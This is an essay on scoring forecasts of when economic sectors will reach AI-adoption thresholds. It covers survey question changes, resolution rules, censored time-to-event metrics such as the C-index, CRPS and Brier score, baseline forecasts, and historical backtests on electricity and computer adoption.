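An executive order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Since the collection that began on October 19, the BTOS question about firms' use of AI has therefore referred to "Super Intelligence or SI," with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison notes that firms last saw the question twelve weeks earlier, under the old name. The examples in the question also changed and now include generative tools for marketing and coding, so the new name may not be the only cause of a change in the results.

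The effect of the wording change looks small so far. Kent Applied lists national rates of 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. Adoption had been rising by about half a point per survey over the summer. At that pace, the next two rates would have been 25.1% and 25.6%, so the actual rates were 0.9 and 0.6 points lower than expected. The health care rate fell 3 points, from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had also fallen 3 points between late January and early February, when the wording stayed the same.

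More changes are likely. According to Learn Laws, the Census Bureau plans to move questions about generative AI and AI's effect on employment into the regular survey. Anyone forecasting to 2035 should expect the question to change several times.

### Rules for resolution

Resolution is the decision on whether a forecast event has happened. Its rules should appear in the same dated document as the forecast and be precise enough for a stranger to apply.

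The rule specifies the table's publisher, file, sector and question, the answer that counts, and how to treat firms that don't know. In the health care survey for the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, 27.6% of firms said they had used AI and 63.0% said they had not. Excluding the remaining 9.4% would raise the adoption rate to 30.5%.

Sector names need the same care. "Health care and social assistance" includes child care, but pharmaceutical companies count as manufacturing, as Allen notes. Sources can also date the same result differently. The Census Bureau's article gives a national rate of 19.8% as of May 3, 2026, the last day it collected answers. Kent Applied lists that result under April 19, the last day the answers describe, and gives 19.5% for May 3.

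Suppose the threshold was adoption by a quarter of health care firms. In the five surveys from early September to November 1, 2026, the sector was at 25.5%, 24.8%, 27.6%, 24.6% and 25.3%, so it crossed the threshold upwards three times. An average of six surveys is steadier and covers every firm in the sample once, because the Census Bureau divides the sample into six panels that take turns. If a single survey has a standard error of 2 points, the average has one of about 0.8. Two sectors would need to be about 2.3 points apart to be distinguishable with 95% confidence using the average, compared with 5.5 points using a single survey.

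The six-survey average for health care first reached 25% in the survey ending October 4, when it was 25.02%. The inputs are rounded to one decimal place, so the true average could be slightly below 25%. The rule should therefore specify the rounding and whether later revisions count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* states that the Bureau does not edit the answers, so a firm's mistaken answer stays in the data.

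A complete rule might read: "Finance crosses the threshold when the share of firms answering yes to the BTOS question on current AI use, averaged over six consecutive surveys as first published and rounded to one decimal place, is at least 50.0%. The crossing date is the last day covered by the sixth survey."

The Census Bureau could stop the BTOS or drop the question, so the forecaster also names a second series, which needs its own threshold. In late 2025, 33% of professional services firms used AI according to the BTOS, but 62% of the sector's workers did according to the RPS. If the forecaster switched from the BTOS to the RPS and kept a threshold of half, a forecast that had missed would count as correct. The forecaster could use the RPS only to decide which sector is ahead, since the two surveys nearly agree on that.

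An **overlap period** is a time when both series, or both versions of a question, are available, and it can be used to convert one into the other. For the fallback survey, the forecaster can create an overlap by recording both surveys from the start, for at least a year. When a question changes, only the agency can create one, by asking comparable firms both versions at the same time.

Each sector needs its own translation. The November 2025 change raised the national rate by about 0.61 in log-odds. Applying the same shift to the old rate for professional services gives 34.9%, close to the actual 33.2%. For manufacturing it gives 8.4%, well below the actual 12.2%, which would require a shift of about 1.03.

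Thresholds need translating too. If someone had forecast when 10% of manufacturers would use AI, the sector would have passed that threshold as soon as the question changed. With a shift of 1.03, 10% on the old question corresponds to about 24% on the new one. This assumes the shift stays the same as adoption rises, which a few months of overlap could not confirm.

**Breaks.** A workable procedure for a changed question could have four steps:

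1. Extend the trend of the previous six months and compare it with the first six surveys after the change. If the national average is within two points of the trend, and no sector in the forecast has moved by more than its sampling error allows, continue with the same series. The change of November 2025 would fail this test.
2. If the change is larger and an overlap exists, translate each sector's threshold and publish the result before scoring anything.
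3. If there is no overlap, score crossings due before the change on the old question. For later dates, switch to the fallback series and the threshold set for it.
4. If the fallback is also unavailable, declare the forecast unresolved and keep it on the list.

The same steps must apply to every forecast in the set, including the baseline's, because a forecaster will be more eager to cancel a failing forecast. Ideally someone else decides, without seeing which forecasts would benefit.

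## Scoring order, dates and confidence

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster publishes median dates for six invented sectors. Each median date is a year, and the forecaster gives the sector an even chance of crossing its adoption threshold by the end of that year. Scoring takes place at the end of 2034, the closing date.

| Sector | Forecast median | Actual crossing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 |
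| B | 2028 | 2027 |
| C | 2029 | 2030 |
| D | 2031 | 2032 |
| E | 2033 | Not by the end of 2034 |
| F | 2036 | Not by the end of 2034 |

Statisticians call this time-to-event data. Most of the methods for scoring it come from medicine, where the event is often a death and some patients are still alive when the study ends. Sectors E and F are *right-censored*, which means the tester knows only that they did not cross before 2035.

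### Why the unfinished cases count

Scoring only the sectors that have crossed gives a forecaster who always expects adoption too soon a better score than they deserve. It leaves out every forecast whose date has passed without a crossing, and those forecasts were too early. Here, it would count the four sectors that have crossed, each of which the forecaster missed by one year, but leave out E, which was forecast to cross in 2033 and hadn't done so by the end of 2034.

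The shortcut of scoring only the finished sectors can even change which forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecasts 2029 for all six sectors and another forecasts 2032. On the four finished sectors, they miss by an average of 1.75 and 2.75 years, so the first seems better. If E and F cross in 2035, the averages over all six are 3.2 and 2.8 years, and the second is better. If E and F cross later than that, each extra year adds the same amount to both totals, so the second forecaster stays ahead.

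In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the general problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes. They compared the best possible forecast with one they deliberately set 2.5 units too high. Across all outcomes, the average errors were 0.64 and 2.51, respectively. When they kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the biased forecast scored better. But selecting cases by their forecasts is harmless. A tester could fairly score all sectors with forecast dates up to 2033, because that group includes E.

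### Order

Spearman's rank correlation compares the forecast order with the actual order:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of sectors and d is the difference between a sector's forecast rank and its actual rank. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Among the four sectors that have crossed, only A and B swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. For all six, ρ will be 0.94 if E crosses before F and 0.89 if F crosses first. Spearman's correlation works best once every sector has crossed.

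The concordance index, or C-index, can use unfinished cases. It looks at pairs of sectors and counts how many the forecast put in the right order:

C = pairs in the right order / comparable pairs

A pair is comparable if the tester knows which sector crossed first. The four finished sectors form six such pairs. Each of the four is also known to have crossed before both E and F, which adds eight more. E and F are not comparable with each other. The forecast puts only A and B in the wrong order, so C is 13/14, or 0.93. A pair with tied forecasts counts as half correct. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

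Moving every forecast ten years later, to 2037, 2038, 2039, 2041, 2043 and 2046, leaves the concordance index at 13/14 but raises the average error for the four finished sectors from 1 year to 9.5 years. Forecasts can put every sector in the right order and still get the dates wrong. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point with a model that predicts every waiting time to be twice its true length.

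People often overlook this limitation. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on time-to-event prediction from 2023 to 2025 and found that 67% used the most common version of the C-index. About 72% fell short in matching their scores to their stated aims, handling censored cases, or both.

The C-index also gives every pair the same weight. A pair that crosses in the wrong order counts as one wrong pair whether its forecasts are one year apart, as with A and B, or four years apart, as with A and D. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) proposes a version that shows how well a model discriminates at different distances between predictions. A sector forecaster can get much of the benefit by also reporting the C-index for only the pairs whose forecasts are at least three years apart.

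### Dates

The simplest score for dates is the absolute error in years. To include the censored sectors, the tester can treat every forecast or outcome after the closing date as 2035. E then has an error of two years, from 2033 to 2035. F has no error, because the forecaster expected it to cross after 2034 and it has not yet crossed.

The forecasting site Metaculus treats outcomes outside a question's range similarly. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it scores them like a yes-or-no question, using the total probability the forecaster placed beyond the limit.

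The error in years ignores how confident the forecaster was. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) uses the whole probability distribution. With yearly data, it is:

CRPS = Σ (F(t) − O(t))², summed over each year t up to the closing date

F(t) is the forecast probability that the sector crosses by the end of year t. O(t) is 1 if it has crossed by then and 0 if not. The result is in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster puts all the probability on a single year, the CRPS equals the capped error just described.

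Suppose the forecaster gives every sector a 10% chance of crossing by the end of the year two years before its median year, rising to 30%, 50% and 70% by the end of each of the next three years. From the second year after the median, the probability stays at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance of never crossing. For E, the probabilities are 10% by 2031, 30% by 2032, 50% by 2033 and 70% by 2034. Because E did not cross, its score is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.84 years.

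| Sector | Capped error | Capped error with forecasts ten years later | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.48 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0.46 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0.84 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.51 |

Expressing uncertainty reduces the forecaster's penalty from 1.0 to 0.51 years. The late forecasts have the same C-index as the originals, but their penalty on this score is almost four times as large.

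This is a yearly version of a formula from Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. They cut off the forecast at the closing date, just as the data are cut off, and then apply the ordinary score. The resulting score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

The sum has to stop at the closing date even for sectors that have crossed. Otherwise a 10% chance of never crossing would add 0.01 to the score every year forever. An earlier censored CRPS, from *Countdown Regression* (2018), stopped the sum only for cases where the event had not yet happened, and Jonkers and colleagues report that later work found it was not always proper.

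No score can make up for missing years. Two forecasters who agree up to 2034 get the same score, even if one expects F to cross in 2036 and the other in 2060.

### Confidence

The *Brier score* tests the probabilities for one fixed date:

BS(t) = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability that sector i has crossed by date t, and oᵢ is 1 if it has and 0 if not. The forecaster's probabilities of crossing by the end of 2030 are 90%, 90%, 70%, 30%, 0% and 0% for sectors A to F. The first three sectors have crossed by then, so the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09)/6, or 0.03. At the end of 2034 the score is 0.09, almost entirely because the forecaster gave 70% to E, which had not crossed. Forecasting 50% for every sector would score 0.25.

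The CRPS sums the Brier scores for all the years, so it already covers confidence in general. A separate Brier score is useful when a decision, such as a ministry's 2030 budget, depends on a particular date. The forecaster should name such dates in advance, because otherwise they could pick the year with the best score.

With a common closing date, the tester knows every sector's status on every earlier date. If a survey stops covering some sectors sooner, the tester may not know their later status. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) recommends scoring only the cases whose observation period, fixed in advance, reaches the date in question. If a sector was due to be surveyed only until 2031, the tester should leave it out of the 2034 Brier score, even if it crossed in 2029. Keeping such sectors only if they had crossed would again favor forecasters who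 expect early adoption.

Kvamme and Borgan saw this happen with data from a music streaming service. One of their models ignored customers whose observation period had ended, which made it overestimate how many would cancel. The usual correction gives more weight to cases that resemble the missing ones. With the most common version, the biased model scored better at long horizons than a model that handled the censoring properly.

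Why the data are missing also matters. A closing date fixed in advance doesn't depend on how adoption turns out. But a statistical agency might drop a sector because too few firms in it use AI, and the remaining sectors would then make adoption look faster than it is. Lillelund and colleagues warn that the standard scores are all biased when missing data depend on the outcome in ways that the cases' known characteristics don't explain.

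*Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecaster's stated ranges. In the example, each range runs from two years before the median to two years after and has a 90% chance of containing the crossing. A, B, C and D all crossed within their ranges. E and F could still cross within theirs, which run to 2035 and 2038, so coverage will be between four and six out of six.

Forecasters can get high coverage simply by giving very wide ranges. The interval score, given in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), penalizes both width and misses:

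interval score = width + (2/p) · years by which the outcome falls outside

Here p is the probability outside the range, split equally between the two ends. For an 80% range, p is 0.2, so each year between the outcome and the nearest end of a range that misses it adds 10 to the score. A range from 2029 to 2033 scores 4 if it contains the outcome and 24 if the sector crosses in 2035. A range from 2027 to 2045 scores 18 if it contains the outcome. For censored sectors, the tester can again treat all dates after 2034 as 2035.

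A coverage test checks one range at a time. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) introduced D-calibration, which tests the whole distribution and can include censored cases. For each sector, the tester looks up the probability the forecaster gave to a crossing by the date it actually happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the scale. A chi-squared test then checks whether the actual counts differ from the expected ones by more than chance would explain.

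Six sectors are too few for ten groups, but two groups are enough to show the method:

1. B crossed before its median and goes in the lower half. A, C and D crossed after theirs and go in the upper half.
2. E has already passed its median, so it belongs in the upper half whenever it crosses.
3. F had only a 10% chance of crossing by the end of 2034. Its final value lies somewhere in the remaining 90% of the scale, of which 40 points are below the median and 50 above. The lower half therefore gets 40/90 of a case and the upper half gets 50/90.
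4. The totals are 1.44 and 4.56, compared with an expected 3 in each half. The chi-squared statistic is 1.56²/3 + 1.56²/3, or about 1.6.

The forecasts lean early, but this could easily be chance, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get a result at least this uneven about one time in five.

*On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) points out that the original test assumes the event eventually happens. Some sectors may never reach their threshold, so the forecaster can reserve the top of the scale for "never" (the top 10% in this example). The rule for spreading censored cases then stays the same.

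A forecast can pass this test because most of its cases are unfinished. Sector F was split almost evenly between the two halves because hardly any of its probability had been tested. If all six sectors had been like F, almost any forecast would have passed.

Real models can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) reexamined a published model of hard-drive failures with a C-index of 0.958. The original paper had not reported calibration, and the model failed the D-calibration test. However, actual failure rates exceeded the average predictions by only 1 to 2 percentage points over one to three years. With a lot of data, a model can fail the test because of errors that hardly matter in practice, so the tester should report the size of the error as well as the test result.

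### The baselines to beat

A score needs a reference for comparison, because even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities won't score zero. If each sector has a 70% chance of crossing, the best possible Brier score averages 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Da Silva and Alvares found that models predicting when people would leave online communities made larger errors at longer horizons. But at every horizon the models beat a simple reference that gave everyone the same probabilities, and their advantage did not clearly shrink as the horizon grew.

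Four simple forecasts make useful baselines for sector frameworks:

- **Persistence**, as described earlier, keeps the sectors in their present order by applying one growth rate to all of them. Beating it shows that the framework can predict changes in the order. Backtests on earlier technologies can show how hard that usually is.
- **One common date** assumes that all sectors cross together, at a date based on their average adoption. It tests whether distinguishing between sectors helps at all.
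- **Own trend** extends each sector's recent growth in log-odds in a straight line. It uses no information about why sectors differ.
- **A single-factor rule** ranks the sectors by one easily measured characteristic, such as firm size or digital intensity. For a framework like that of Hodak and colleagues, it tests whether the other fourteen factors add anything.

In the example, adoption was measured at the end of 2025 and 2026, and the common growth rate is 0.4. Sector E was at 15% at the end of 2026, so its log-odds were −1.73. The persistence forecast is that E will reach 50% after 1.73/0.4 = 4.3 years, or 2031. E's log-odds had risen by only 0.26 in the past year, so its own trend gives 1.73/0.26 = 6.7 years, which is 2033. The six sectors averaged 20%, which gives a common date of 2030. The firm-size rule assigns the six persistence dates in order of firm size, with the earliest going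 to the sector with the largest firms.

| Sector | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Persistence | Common date | Own trend | Firm size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 2028 | 2030 | 2027 | 2028 |
| B | 23% | 30% | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 | 2031 |
| D | 7% | 10% | 2032 | 2030 | 2032 | 2032 |
| E | 12% | 15% | 2031 | 2030 | 2033 | 2029 |
| F | 4% | 5% | 2034 | 2030 | 2039 | 2034 |

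The own-trend baseline is sensitive to survey error. A sector that rises from 10% to 12% in a year would need another 9.7 years to reach 50%, but only 4.8 years if the second figure should have been 14%. Sampling errors of that size are common in BTOS sector estimates, so the tester should fit the trend to many surveys. Those surveys should all use the same question, or the November 2025 change in the question would look like rapid growth.

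### Skill scores

A *skill score* is the share of the baseline's error that the framework removes. For scores where zero is perfect, such as the error in years, the CRPS and the Brier score, the formula is:

skill = 1 − (framework's score / baseline's score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse. For the C-index, where 1 is perfect, the equivalent formula is:

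skill = (C of framework − C of baseline) / (1 − C of baseline)

The framework in the example has an average capped error of 1.0 year and orders 13 of the 14 comparable pairs correctly. When two of a baseline's dates fall in the same year, their underlying ranking decides the order.

| Baseline | Average capped error | Framework's skill on dates | Pairs in the right order | Framework's skill on order |
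|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.33 years | 0.25 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Common date | 2.83 years | 0.65 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Own trend | 0.83 years | −0.20 | 13 | 0.00 |
| Firm size | 1.67 years | 0.40 | 10 | 0.75 |

The framework beats persistence because it correctly predicts that D crosses before E, although E was ahead in 2026. Its lead is largest over the common date, but that baseline does not order the sectors and gets seven pairs only because ties count as half. Extending each sector's own trend gets as many pairs right and slightly better dates, so in this example the framework adds nothing to a forecast anyone could make from two years of survey data.

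To compare Brier scores, the tester also has to give the baselines probabilities. The simplest way is to put the framework's spread around their dates. With that spread, the persistence baseline has a Brier score of 0.18 at the end of 2034 and the framework has 0.09, for a skill of 0.51.

Forecasters who report only the comparison with the common date can make almost any framework look good. They should therefore list all the baselines and their settings in the document published in advance, including the common growth rate and the single factor, and report every comparison in the results. The skill scores are also very unstable with only six sectors. If C had crossed in 2029 instead of 2030, the framework's skill on dates against the own-trend baseline would have been 0.17 instead of −0.20.

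## Backtesting on electricity, computers and later technologies

Forecasts of adoption dates in the 2030s can't be checked until then. A *backtest* checks the forecasting framework now by applying it to a past technology, using only information available when that technology was new. For example, a tester could score US industries as they stood in 1971, predict the order in which they would computerize, and compare the prediction with their computer use in 2001. The main difficulty is that everyone involved already knows how computers turned out.

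### The procedure

1. Choose the technologies with a rule that someone could have applied at the time, such as "every technology that at least two of these five trade journals called promising for business in 1970." Such a rule also picks up failures like AT&T's Picturephone, a video telephone that went on sale that year and attracted few customers.
2. Set a forecast date for each technology, such as five years after its first commercial sale.
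3. Score the sectors using only documents published before that date.
4. Keep the outcome from the judges who do the scoring.
5. Fit the weights on all the technologies except one, and use them to predict the one left out. Repeat this for each technology in turn.
6. Score the predictions and the baselines with the same measures.

With m technologies, the result is an average of m scores:

leave-one-out score = (1/m) · Σ S(pⱼ, yⱼ)

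Here yⱼ is the outcome for technology j, pⱼ is the prediction from weights fitted on the other m − 1 technologies, and S is a score such as the C-index or the CRPS.

The tester has to leave out all of a technology's sectors together. If banking's computer history stays in the data while the tester predicts insurance, the fitted weights already reflect how fast computers spread. The tester should also leave out closely related technologies together, such as the internet and cloud computing. A stricter version fits the weights only on earlier technologies, as a real forecaster would have had to, but then predictions for the first few technologies rest on almost no data.

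Hiding the outcome from the judges is the hardest step. The tester can remove the names of the sector and the technology, but a judge who reads about an industry that keeps accounts for millions of depositors will recognize banking. It helps to ask the judges afterwards what they thought they were scoring, and to report separately the cases they guessed correctly. Mechanical scoring rules, like Gupta and Kumar's keyword search, reduce the influence of what judges remember. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because its training data cover how computers and the internet spread.

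### How shortcuts inflate the result

Suppose cultural resistance to change was unrelated to which sectors adopted computers, but a judge's memory of the outcome accounts for a quarter of the variation in the resistance scores. The scores will then have a correlation of 0.5 (the square root of a quarter) with adoption, and resistance will wrongly appear to be a good predictor.

Fitting and testing the weights on the same technology has a similar effect. In a linear regression, p useless factors explain on average p/(n − 1) of the variation among n sectors. With 15 factors and 20 sectors, they would explain on average 15/19, or 79%, of the variation, although the weights would not help predict adoption of the next technology.

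Leaving failed technologies out of a backtest makes optimistic forecasts look calibrated. Suppose the selection rule yields ten technologies, and within 20 years five of them cross the adoption threshold in 80% of sectors and the other five in 5%. A forecaster who gives every sector an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated on the five successes, with a Brier score of 0.16. Over all ten technologies the score is 0.385, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every sector.

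This mistake is easy to make because much of the historical research concerns "general-purpose technologies" such as steam, electricity and computers. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) uses a definition under which such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and makes further inventions easier, so a tester who picks from a list of them has selected the technologies by their outcome.

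Later data revisions are harder to notice. Jovanovic and Rousseau's computer data are in constant 1996 dollars, which were not available in 1971. These figures value old computers at later prices, which were far lower. For example, suppose one sector has 4% of its capital in hardware and another has 3% in software, so the first is ahead at the prices of the time. If revaluing them with a later price index cuts hardware by nine-tenths and software by half, the shares become about 0.4% and 1.5%, and the second sector is ahead. A tester who takes both the starting order and the outcome from the revised series will find more agreement than a forecaster could have achieved with the original figures.

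Economic inputs can also reflect the outcome being predicted. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, points out that an innovation's cost and profitability change partly because it spreads, as suppliers add capacity and users learn what needs improving. A tester who uses average profitability over the whole period is therefore predicting adoption partly from its own effects. The profitability that firms expected on the forecast date would be a fair input.

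### How long the first order lasted

The persistence baseline, which keeps sectors in their present order, requires no judges or weights. Jovanovic and Rousseau's figures show how well it would have done. For electricity, they ranked 15 US manufacturing sectors by the share of their horsepower that came from electric motors. For information technology (IT), they ranked 62 sectors by the share of computers, related equipment and software in their capital stock. They then calculated rank correlations between different years.

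| Electricity, 15 sectors | Correlation | IT, 62 sectors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 and 1899 | 0.71 | 1961 and 1971 | 0.65 |
| 1889 and 1929 | 0.64 | 1961 and 2001 | 0.56 |
| 1899 and 1929 | 0.72 | 1971 and 2001 | 0.68 |
| 1919 and 1929 | 0.87 | 1991 and 2001 | 0.91 |

A correlation of 0.64 among 15 sectors means that a sector typically ended three or four places from where it started. If the data are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.7 means that about 75% of pairs stay in the same order, and 0.9 means about 86% do. A framework that orders 80% of pairs correctly would then have a skill of 0.2 against persistence over 30 years. Over the last ten years in the table, its skill would be about −0.4, because copying the old ranking would have done better.

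Frameworks have the best chance of beating persistence early in a technology's adoption. The ranking of sectors by IT changed more in the ten years after 1961 than in the ten years after 1991, probably because computers were so rare in 1961 that a few purchases could move a sector several places.

Jovanovic and Rousseau describe the IT correlations as even higher than those for electricity, but the most comparable figures don't support this. They start each era in the year the technology reached 1% in the median sector, 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT. The correlation is 0.72 for electricity over the 30 years from 1899, and 0.68 for IT over the 30 years from 1971. The difference means little, because with 15 sectors a measured correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

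Electricity also shows that the choice of end year can make persistence look weak or strong. The 1889 ranking has a correlation of 0.49 with the 1939 ranking but 0.80 with the 1954 ranking, so a tester should report more than one pair of years.

Persistence did much worse at predicting how sectors gave up steam. Sectors' steam shares in 1899 had a correlation of 0.83 with their shares in 1909, but only 0.26 with their shares in 1939. The persistence baseline may therefore be easier to beat when forecasting which sectors will abandon an old technology first than when forecasting which will adopt a new one first.

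### Why these rankings do not test dates

If every sector had electrified 20 years later, the order could have been the same. And because sectors differ in their growth rates and ceilings, their ranking by share in 1929 may not match the order in which they crossed a given threshold.

A tester could compare forecast dates for electricity with the year when electric motors first supplied half of each sector's horsepower. The sector figures are mostly ten years apart, so most of these crossing dates are uncertain. If a sector went from 40% in 1909 to 70% in 1919, a logistic curve through the two points puts the crossing in 1912, but the sector could have reached 50% in any year between 1909 and 1919. An error of two or three years on such data is therefore weak evidence about a forecast's accuracy.

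A threshold of half the capital stock would not work for IT, because IT remained well below that even in leading sectors. A threshold of 5% would distinguish sectors better. Six of the 62 sectors had passed it by 1975, while some others did not adopt much IT until after 1985.

Even a forecaster who got the order right could have been badly wrong about the pace. Electrification took about 35 years to level off. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, IT spread more slowly, and its adoption was still rising when they wrote. A forecaster in 1971 who applied electricity's growth rate to computers would have predicted adoption too early in most sectors. The forecaster could not have spotted the error from falling prices, because the price of IT fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that rapid price falls may have slowed adoption, since a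 firm that expects much cheaper computers next year has a reason to wait.

### Do sector factors explain speed?

The classic attempt to explain speed is Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve industrial innovations. Mansfield fitted a logistic curve to each one to get its growth rate k, and then explained the differences between the rates with this formula:

k = Z + 0.530 · P − 0.027 · S

P is profitability, measured as the payback period that firms in the industry normally accepted divided by the innovation's own payback period. S is the cost of the investment as a percentage of the firm's assets. The weight on S is a tenth of the 0.27 in Stokey's account. Z is the industry's constant: −0.29 for brewing, −0.52 for steel, −0.57 for coal and −0.59 for railroads.

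The constants measure how much the rate of adoption differed between industries when profitability and cost were equal. For an innovation with a P of 1.6 that costs 2% of a firm's assets, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.50 in brewing and 0.20 on the railroads. Going from 10% to 90% of firms would therefore take about 9 years in brewing and 22 on the railroads. Four industries are too few to identify the cause of this difference. Brewers may have competed harder, had fewer rules to follow or been less cautious.

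According to Metcalfe, profitability and cost typically explain about nine-tenths of the variation in growth rates. With random data, the six fitted numbers would explain only 5/11 of the variation on average, or 45%, so the small sample alone does not account for the close fit. But firms may not have been able to estimate P accurately when an innovation was new.

Mansfield's measure of adoption was also fairly shallow, because he counted firms that had started to use an innovation, whether or not they had finished switching to it. He later found that, of 30 randomly chosen railroads that had switched from steam to diesel locomotives, more than 70% had needed over eight years to complete the change, and 10% had needed over 14 years. Jovanovic and Rousseau's horsepower and capital shares measure depth of use, so a framework could do well on Mansfield's data and poorly on theirs.

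Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki argue that comparing groups by the growth rates of fitted curves can give badly biased results. They propose using Gini's mean difference instead, which is the average number of years between the adoption dates of two randomly chosen adopters. For an exact logistic curve with growth rate k, this is 2/k, or about 7 years when k is 0.29. Unlike k, it has a clear meaning for curves that are not logistic. Unfinished diffusion still needs special treatment because the latest adopters are missing from the data.

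In a backtest, Mansfield's formula can predict an innovation left out of the data if other innovations from the same industry remain. It cannot predict anything for a fifth industry, which has no constant. In the 1970s, A. W. Blackman and colleagues addressed this by replacing the constants with an *innovation index*, a score for how innovative each industry is. Pellegrino and Reed, in *Energy, Economic, and Environmental Impacts of Advanced Technology in the Process Industries*, give the resulting formula:

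k = 0.222 · I + 0.530 · P − 0.027 · S − 0.316

I is the innovation index. The formula is the kind of sector framework tested here, since it includes a weight and can be used to derive dates. Reproducing Mansfield's constants requires an index of about 0.1 for brewing and −1.2 for railroads. But the historical data behind the formula came from four industries, and three of them had almost the same constant. The contrast between brewing and the other three is thin evidence for a weight that forecasters then applied to other parts of the economy.

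The US Department of Energy's industrial research office nevertheless used the formula for real decisions. In the late 1970s, it required a forecast from a model built around the formula before funding a project, and in the early 1980s it used the results to defend its budget. In their history of this use, Pellegrino and Reed concede that a simplified version of the model gives results only "within a wide margin of error."

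Their example is a low-emission burner for refinery boilers. They forecast 12 burners in operation in 1998, 219 in 2000 and 291 in 2001. Given the assumed market size, adoption would rise from about 4% of its ceiling to 96% in three years, which requires a k of about 2.1. Growth that fast seems unlikely for equipment that lasts 15 years, even if firms can fit it to existing boilers.

Most of this speed comes from profitability. The burner's expected return was 119% a year, and firms required 28%. If P is the ratio of the two, it is about 4.3 and adds 2.3 to the growth rate. A full point on the innovation index adds only 0.22. The forecast therefore depends mostly on a return estimated before the burner was on the market, so checking it against sales would be a very weak test of the sector factor.

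Other reviewers favored the approach, including Packey (1993), whose *Market Penetration of New Energy Technologies* reports successful applications of Blackman's model to transportation systems, nuclear power and car parts. Packey also prefers curves that depend on competitiveness to curves that depend only on time, because a time trend stands in for undefined causes and can only move forward. However, success here can mean a good fit to known data, which a backtest should not count as a prediction.

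Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Review of methods for forecasting the market penetration of new technologies*, written in the 1990s, judged the Mansfield and Blackman approach among the most applicable to electricity supply, but said researchers had not done enough to quantify how that industry adopts technology. Some twenty years after Blackman's work, forecasters still lacked a reliable sector score for electricity supply, one of the industries they most wanted to forecast.

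### Does one technology's order predict the next?

Leave-one-out testing assumes that technologies have something in common. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that this is partly true. Adopters of any general purpose technology bear the cost of *co-invention*, the development of new processes and products that make the technology useful. Organizations that can do this cheaply tend to adopt early. But the benefits differ between technologies. Steam supplied power, the internet made communication cheaper, and AI, in their view, makes prediction cheaper.

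Their main evidence is a reinterpretation of a study of 86,879 US business establishments in 2000. Advanced internet software for managing a firm's internal operations was more common in big cities, where expertise is easier to find. The pattern was reversed for email and web browsing, which were somewhat more common in smaller places, whose firms had more to gain from cheap contact with the outside world. Advanced uses that connected a firm with others, such as online sales, showed no consistent difference between big cities and smaller places.

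This supports the argument about benefits, but it concerns places and not sectors, and it describes a single year. Sectors could still keep a similar order from one technology to the next if their differences in co-invention costs are large enough. A simple model shows what to measure. Let the readiness of sector i for technology j have a general part and a specific part:

readiness = gᵢ + sᵢⱼ

If the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the general part, and vary equally for each technology, the correlation between sectors' readiness for any two technologies is:

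r = var(g) / (var(g) + var(s))

If the two parts vary equally, r is 0.5, and the sector ranking for one technology correctly orders about two-thirds of pairs for the next. Most of the fifteen factors in Hodak and colleagues' framework, such as skills, culture and data, describe the general part. Only a few, such as demand patterns and worker shortages, describe what a sector might gain. By this model, even perfect scores for the general part would correctly order at most about three-quarters of pairs.

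Steam and electricity provide some evidence of transfer. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that most industries that switched quickly to electricity had been heavy users of steam, among them rubber, primary metals and machinery. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because steam and electricity are both measured as shares of total power. A sector that got nearly all its power from steam had little electricity at first and a lot of room to gain it. Existing equipment also made the first step easy for textile mills, which could replace a steam engine with an electric motor and keep the shafts that drove their looms. That advantage depended on the two technologies being compatible, so it would not have helped the mills adopt computers.

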